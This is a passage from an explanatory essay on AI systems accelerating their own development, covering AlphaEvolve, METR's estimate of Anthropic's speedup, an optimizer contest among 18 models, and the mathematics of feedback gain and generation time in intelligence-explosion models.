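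The agents did nearly all of the programming. They also did some of what Solar-Lezama calls invention, since they had to work out how to fit known methods together in 100,000 lines of code. But they did not have to decide what a good compiler would do, and they could always check their work against an older compiler.

This also makes it hard to extend the results to jobs without a reference program. A developer who wants a compiler for a new language has no equivalent of GCC to compare it with. Somebody has to write the tests, or an interpreter that defines the language, before agents can work as Carlini's did. An AI laboratory that wants a more capable model is in a similar position, because no existing model can supply correct answers to questions that every existing model gets wrong.

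### Whether a loop has closed

Claude's C compiler cannot compile itself, because it compiles C but is written in Rust. It depends on the Rust compiler, which people wrote, and it cannot be checked as GCC is, by comparing successive builds of itself. Agents could translate it into C. It would then reach a fixed point after one round of compiling itself, like any other self-hosting compiler, but the first self-compiled version would be slower than the one GCC had built. Judging by the SPEC results, it would take more than three times as long to do the same work.

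The TypeScript compiler has moved away from self-hosting, since it cannot process Go or Rust. Realtime JSer.info's *vercel-labs/tsc-ts* (2026) describes an experimental port of the compiler's Go version back to TypeScript. Such a compiler can check its own source code again, but because it is a faithful copy, doing so would not improve it.

A loop that improved the language model itself would be more important, but neither Carlini's project nor Browne's changed the weights of the model that did the work. Carlini's agents left notes for later sessions, which helped them with this compiler but would not help them write the next one. Carlini later got a better compiler from the same project because Anthropic had trained a better model. Code written by a model can become training data for its successors, but neither project used it that way.

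Some of this work improved the tools that Claude uses. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends on Bun. The new API also reduced the typical wait for the first part of an answer in Claude Code by about 20%. AI Central sees tsc-rs and similar projects as a sign that AI has begun to help design its own infrastructure. It argues that the pace of improvement then no longer depends on how much engineering people can do, but concedes that the feedback is still slow.

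A faster API brings a small gain. If speed is the only benefit, k is close to zero, because the agent is no better at deciding what to write. The same is true of faster builds for a compiler developer.

The API port is also poor evidence that the pace no longer depends on human work. Claude wrote the first version of the main code in a week, but Anthropic did not move public traffic to the new system until September, at least five months later. Most of that time went into finding differences, fixing them and reviewing the fixes. If Claude had written the first version in an hour, the project would have finished only about a week sooner. To shorten it much further, Anthropic would have needed a faster way to verify the new version.

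## AI systems that speed up their own development

Anthropic's engineers needed months to check an API that Claude had rewritten in a week. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, avoids this delay by working only on problems where a computer can score each new program. One of those problems was improving the code that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses, so a better solution helps slightly in producing the next Gemini.

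### How AlphaEvolve works

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions for the task, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores any new version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A Gemini model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
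3. A computer compiles and runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. If the program works and ranks near the top, it joins the database.

AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The selection rules also keep some variety in the database, for example in program length. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive of agents for a similar reason, since a mediocre program may lead to a very good one.

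Like AlphaEvolve, the random superoptimizer STOKE changed programs and kept the promising versions. But most of STOKE's changes were useless, whereas AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which was trained on a great deal of human code and can propose a different method in one step. The evaluator is as important for AlphaEvolve as it was for STOKE, because AlphaEvolve can't start unless someone can write a program that scores the answers.

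### What a 1% gain implies about feedback

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to Google's systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Another change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a routine that many language models run on graphics processors, up to 32.5% faster. Compilers had already optimized the low-level instructions it changed, and engineers rarely edit them by hand.

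The result closest to self-improvement concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work of training a language model. The matrices are too large to multiply in one piece, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens the routine's running time by about 19%, so the routine must have taken only about 5% of the total training time. The team chose it deliberately. Alexander Novikov of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that they look for the critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact.

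The formula for self-optimizing compilers, s(n+1) = 1 + k s(n), gives a rough idea of the feedback. Suppose that a 1% faster Gemini makes the whole of the next round 1% faster, and that the gain from a round is proportional to its speed. Then k is about 0.01. The second round adds 1% of 1%, and the total approaches

1/(1 − 0.01) = 1.0101

so feedback turns a gain of 1% into a gain of 1.01%. Adding the 0.7% from job scheduling raises k to 0.017 and the limit to about 1.017.

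This calculation counts only one or two discoveries, while a company may make many in a year. Thirty separate gains of 1% would make training about 35% faster, if the engineers could find thirty pieces of code with that much room for improvement. The calculation also counts only speed. If a new Gemini proposes better programs than the old one, k could be much larger, and the 1% figure doesn't measure that effect.

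Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how the company used the system over the following year. The system became a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to discard from a cache (a small, fast memory). Similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because experts had spent less time on Klarna's code.

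Other systems also write competitive GPU code. In January 2026 a method called TTT-Discover improved by more than 15% on the best human versions of a routine used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The engineers who set the task thought it used a similar strategy to the best people but carried it out better.

### How much of the work AI does

AlphaEvolve's results are individual improvements, while Anthropic has published broader figures on how much of its development work Claude does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. A securities filing in October put the share for September at over 90%. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic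 on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Claude had done almost none of this work from start to finish earlier in the year. The 26% estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

OpenAI has given an AI system a larger part of model development. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. Luna is not Sol's successor, though, and training a weaker model is easier than building a stronger one.

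The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose people take ten months to develop a new model: three writing code and seven planning, running experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI system wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take seven months, so development would be only 1.43 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Epoch AI, a research group, made a first attempt to list the tasks involved in developing a frontier model and found over sixty, in six categories.

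The figure also gives every line equal weight. When code becomes easy to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as one that draws a chart somebody will look at once. These programs raise AI's share of the code but do little to speed up development of the next model. The FORTRAN compiler, too, soon produced most of the machine code at many sites, but its users still decided what to compute.

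### METR's estimate of the overall speedup

The rate at which new models improve is a more direct measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks, then published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

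METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered this number very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, estimating on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because employees had answered quickly and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

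The philosopher Toby Ord inferred a smaller speedup from the benchmark scores. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimated that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main evidence. But Anthropic removed most of the other evidence from the public report, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

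Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had passed a threshold it had set for itself, two years of progress in one year. It based this partly on what it expected from its next models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

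Even an exact speed of 1.9 would not determine k. If k is 0.9, the formula gives a speed of 1.9 after one round and eventually 10. If k is 0.5, it gives 1.875 after three rounds but never more than 2. Distinguishing these cases takes several comparable measurements, and the published ones are not comparable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi lists earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase need not mean that development sped up between the two estimates.

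### An optimizer contest among 18 models

Researchers can also directly test how well AI systems do parts of the job. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 attempts by 18 AI models to improve the training of a small language model with 124 million weights. The AI models could change the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights during training, and a few related settings. They had to reduce the small model's prediction error to a fixed level in as few training steps as possible.

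The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best result people had claimed was 2,600. The agents knew a better method existed but had no internet access to look it up. Each had a machine with eight powerful GPUs. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with random seeds it could not choose, and the average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand tries.

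Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one after a day. The table gives the results for some of the models. The last column shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 each model closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Time taken | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
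| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together.

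Progress slowed even for the winner, Fable 5, which saved 280 steps in its first day and 284 in the next 7.7 days. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest. It also said that methods from such a contest might not work on large models.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents could read other people's proposals. After about 10,000 training runs, one agent got training down to 2,930 steps, below the human result of 2,990. In a separate phase that required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, though often only to check on the work. The agents started from Muon, an optimizer that came from original human research in 2024 and had cut training time in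 a related contest by 21%.

### A test of original research

The optimizer contest rewarded many small improvements that an agent could combine, and a program scored each one. A model could do well in it and still be poor at research that needs a new idea or has no automatic score.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no automatic score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, access to GPUs, and the open web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who wrote the original paper graded the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

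The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed earlier research. Their judgement was much weaker. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas on the basis of small tests, then never changed direction. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of running a better study. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

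This is detailed evidence from a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 in the optimizer contest. They also do not know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving measurable scores. If most comes from improving scores, the optimizer contest is the better guide.

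### Generation time

The feedback gain k describes how much each round contributes but not how long a round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

Many models of self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = c Aʳ

where A is the system's ability and c is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite at a definite date, and its graph approaches a vertical line called an asymptote. For example, if r is 2 and both c and the starting ability are 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Ability reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1.

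The equation assumes that every improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, a company has to finish a new model before it can use it. With one round per unit of time, the same rule becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

and ability goes through the values 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is extremely fast growth, but ability is finite after every round. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so no asymptote can occur, however much each round adds. To get one, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

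The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and the speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. The table compares this with a version in which no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

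| Doublings completed | Speed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 years | 7.75 years |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, the second one settles into ordinary exponential growth. It has no asymptote, but its speed still doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year.

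The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the time per round approaches zero, but the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is again no asymptote. If the times do shrink fast enough, adding the same improvement each round is sufficient, because infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

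However, shorter rounds can't make up for a k below 1. With k = 0.5, the speed never exceeds 2, and shorter rounds only make it approach that limit sooner.

The feedback loops that contribute to AI run at very different speeds. A new chipmaking technology can take decades to develop and a better training method can take months, while an agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the fastest loops will quickly run out of improvements if nothing else changes. The ELITE coding agent fits this pattern, since it completed its rounds of self-modification in a few hours but gained much less from the later ones.

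METR's report gives a rough idea of the pace at Anthropic, which finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The models were finished a month or two apart, but the time needed for one model to help develop the next may be longer. If the training runs overlapped, each model could have contributed little to the design of the next.

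A minimum generation time seems very likely, so a literal asymptote seems unlikely. This is only partly reassuring, because even if the speedup stopped growing once AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A few years of measurements cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote, as the first rows of the table show.

### Whether the compiler's ceiling applies

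A self-compiled compiler follows the same rules as its predecessor, and an agent that edits only its scaffold keeps the same language model. Training a new model changes the weights, so the limit that unchanged rules place on the compiler does not apply.

Prime Intellect's contest provides some evidence that successor models are better at this work. After a day with the same starting program, Opus 5 had reduced the number of steps to 3,045, compared with 3,180 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced it to 3,160, compared with 3,234 for GPT-5.5. Both differences are larger than the 54 steps that typically separate two attempts by the same model at that point. The comparison is close to the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same program.

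Better results from newer models don't show that the older models' help caused the improvement. People also designed the new models and supplied more data and computing power, and the results could have been the same if AI had contributed nothing. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is better evidence that AI systems are speeding up their own development, although outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

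The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but thinks the feedback is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a k of 1, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2. By the formula, feedback would then add at most 25% to the improvement that comes from people and other outside causes.

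One reason to expect a low k is that research depends on experiments, which take time and computing power. If experiments fill half of each development cycle and AI can't shorten them, even instant thinking only doubles the pace. An AI system that has ten times as many ideas needs ten times as many chips to test them all in the same way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis's team in AI as Normal Technology, adds that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are removed. Few people foresaw how much energy infrastructure AI would need until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

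METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and new algorithms at Anthropic, and found no sign that they would stop progress in the next 12 months. This counts against a very low ceiling on progress in the near future. But METR changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the public report. Other companies may be at a different stage. FutureSearch reports that Google listed its own warning thresholds for automated AI research as "not reached" when it released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn.

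Researchers can save computing time by testing ideas on small models first. Latent Space describes a run in which an agent made about 700 changes to a training program without human help. Improvements found on a smaller model also worked on one with twice as many layers, cutting its training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. When each test takes so little computing time, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked.

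This approach is less useful for questions that researchers can answer only with a full-sized model. A company can do only a few training runs that each occupy much of its computing power for weeks or months, so it has to choose well among ideas it can't test beforehand. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were worst at this kind of choice, and people still direct the research at Anthropic.
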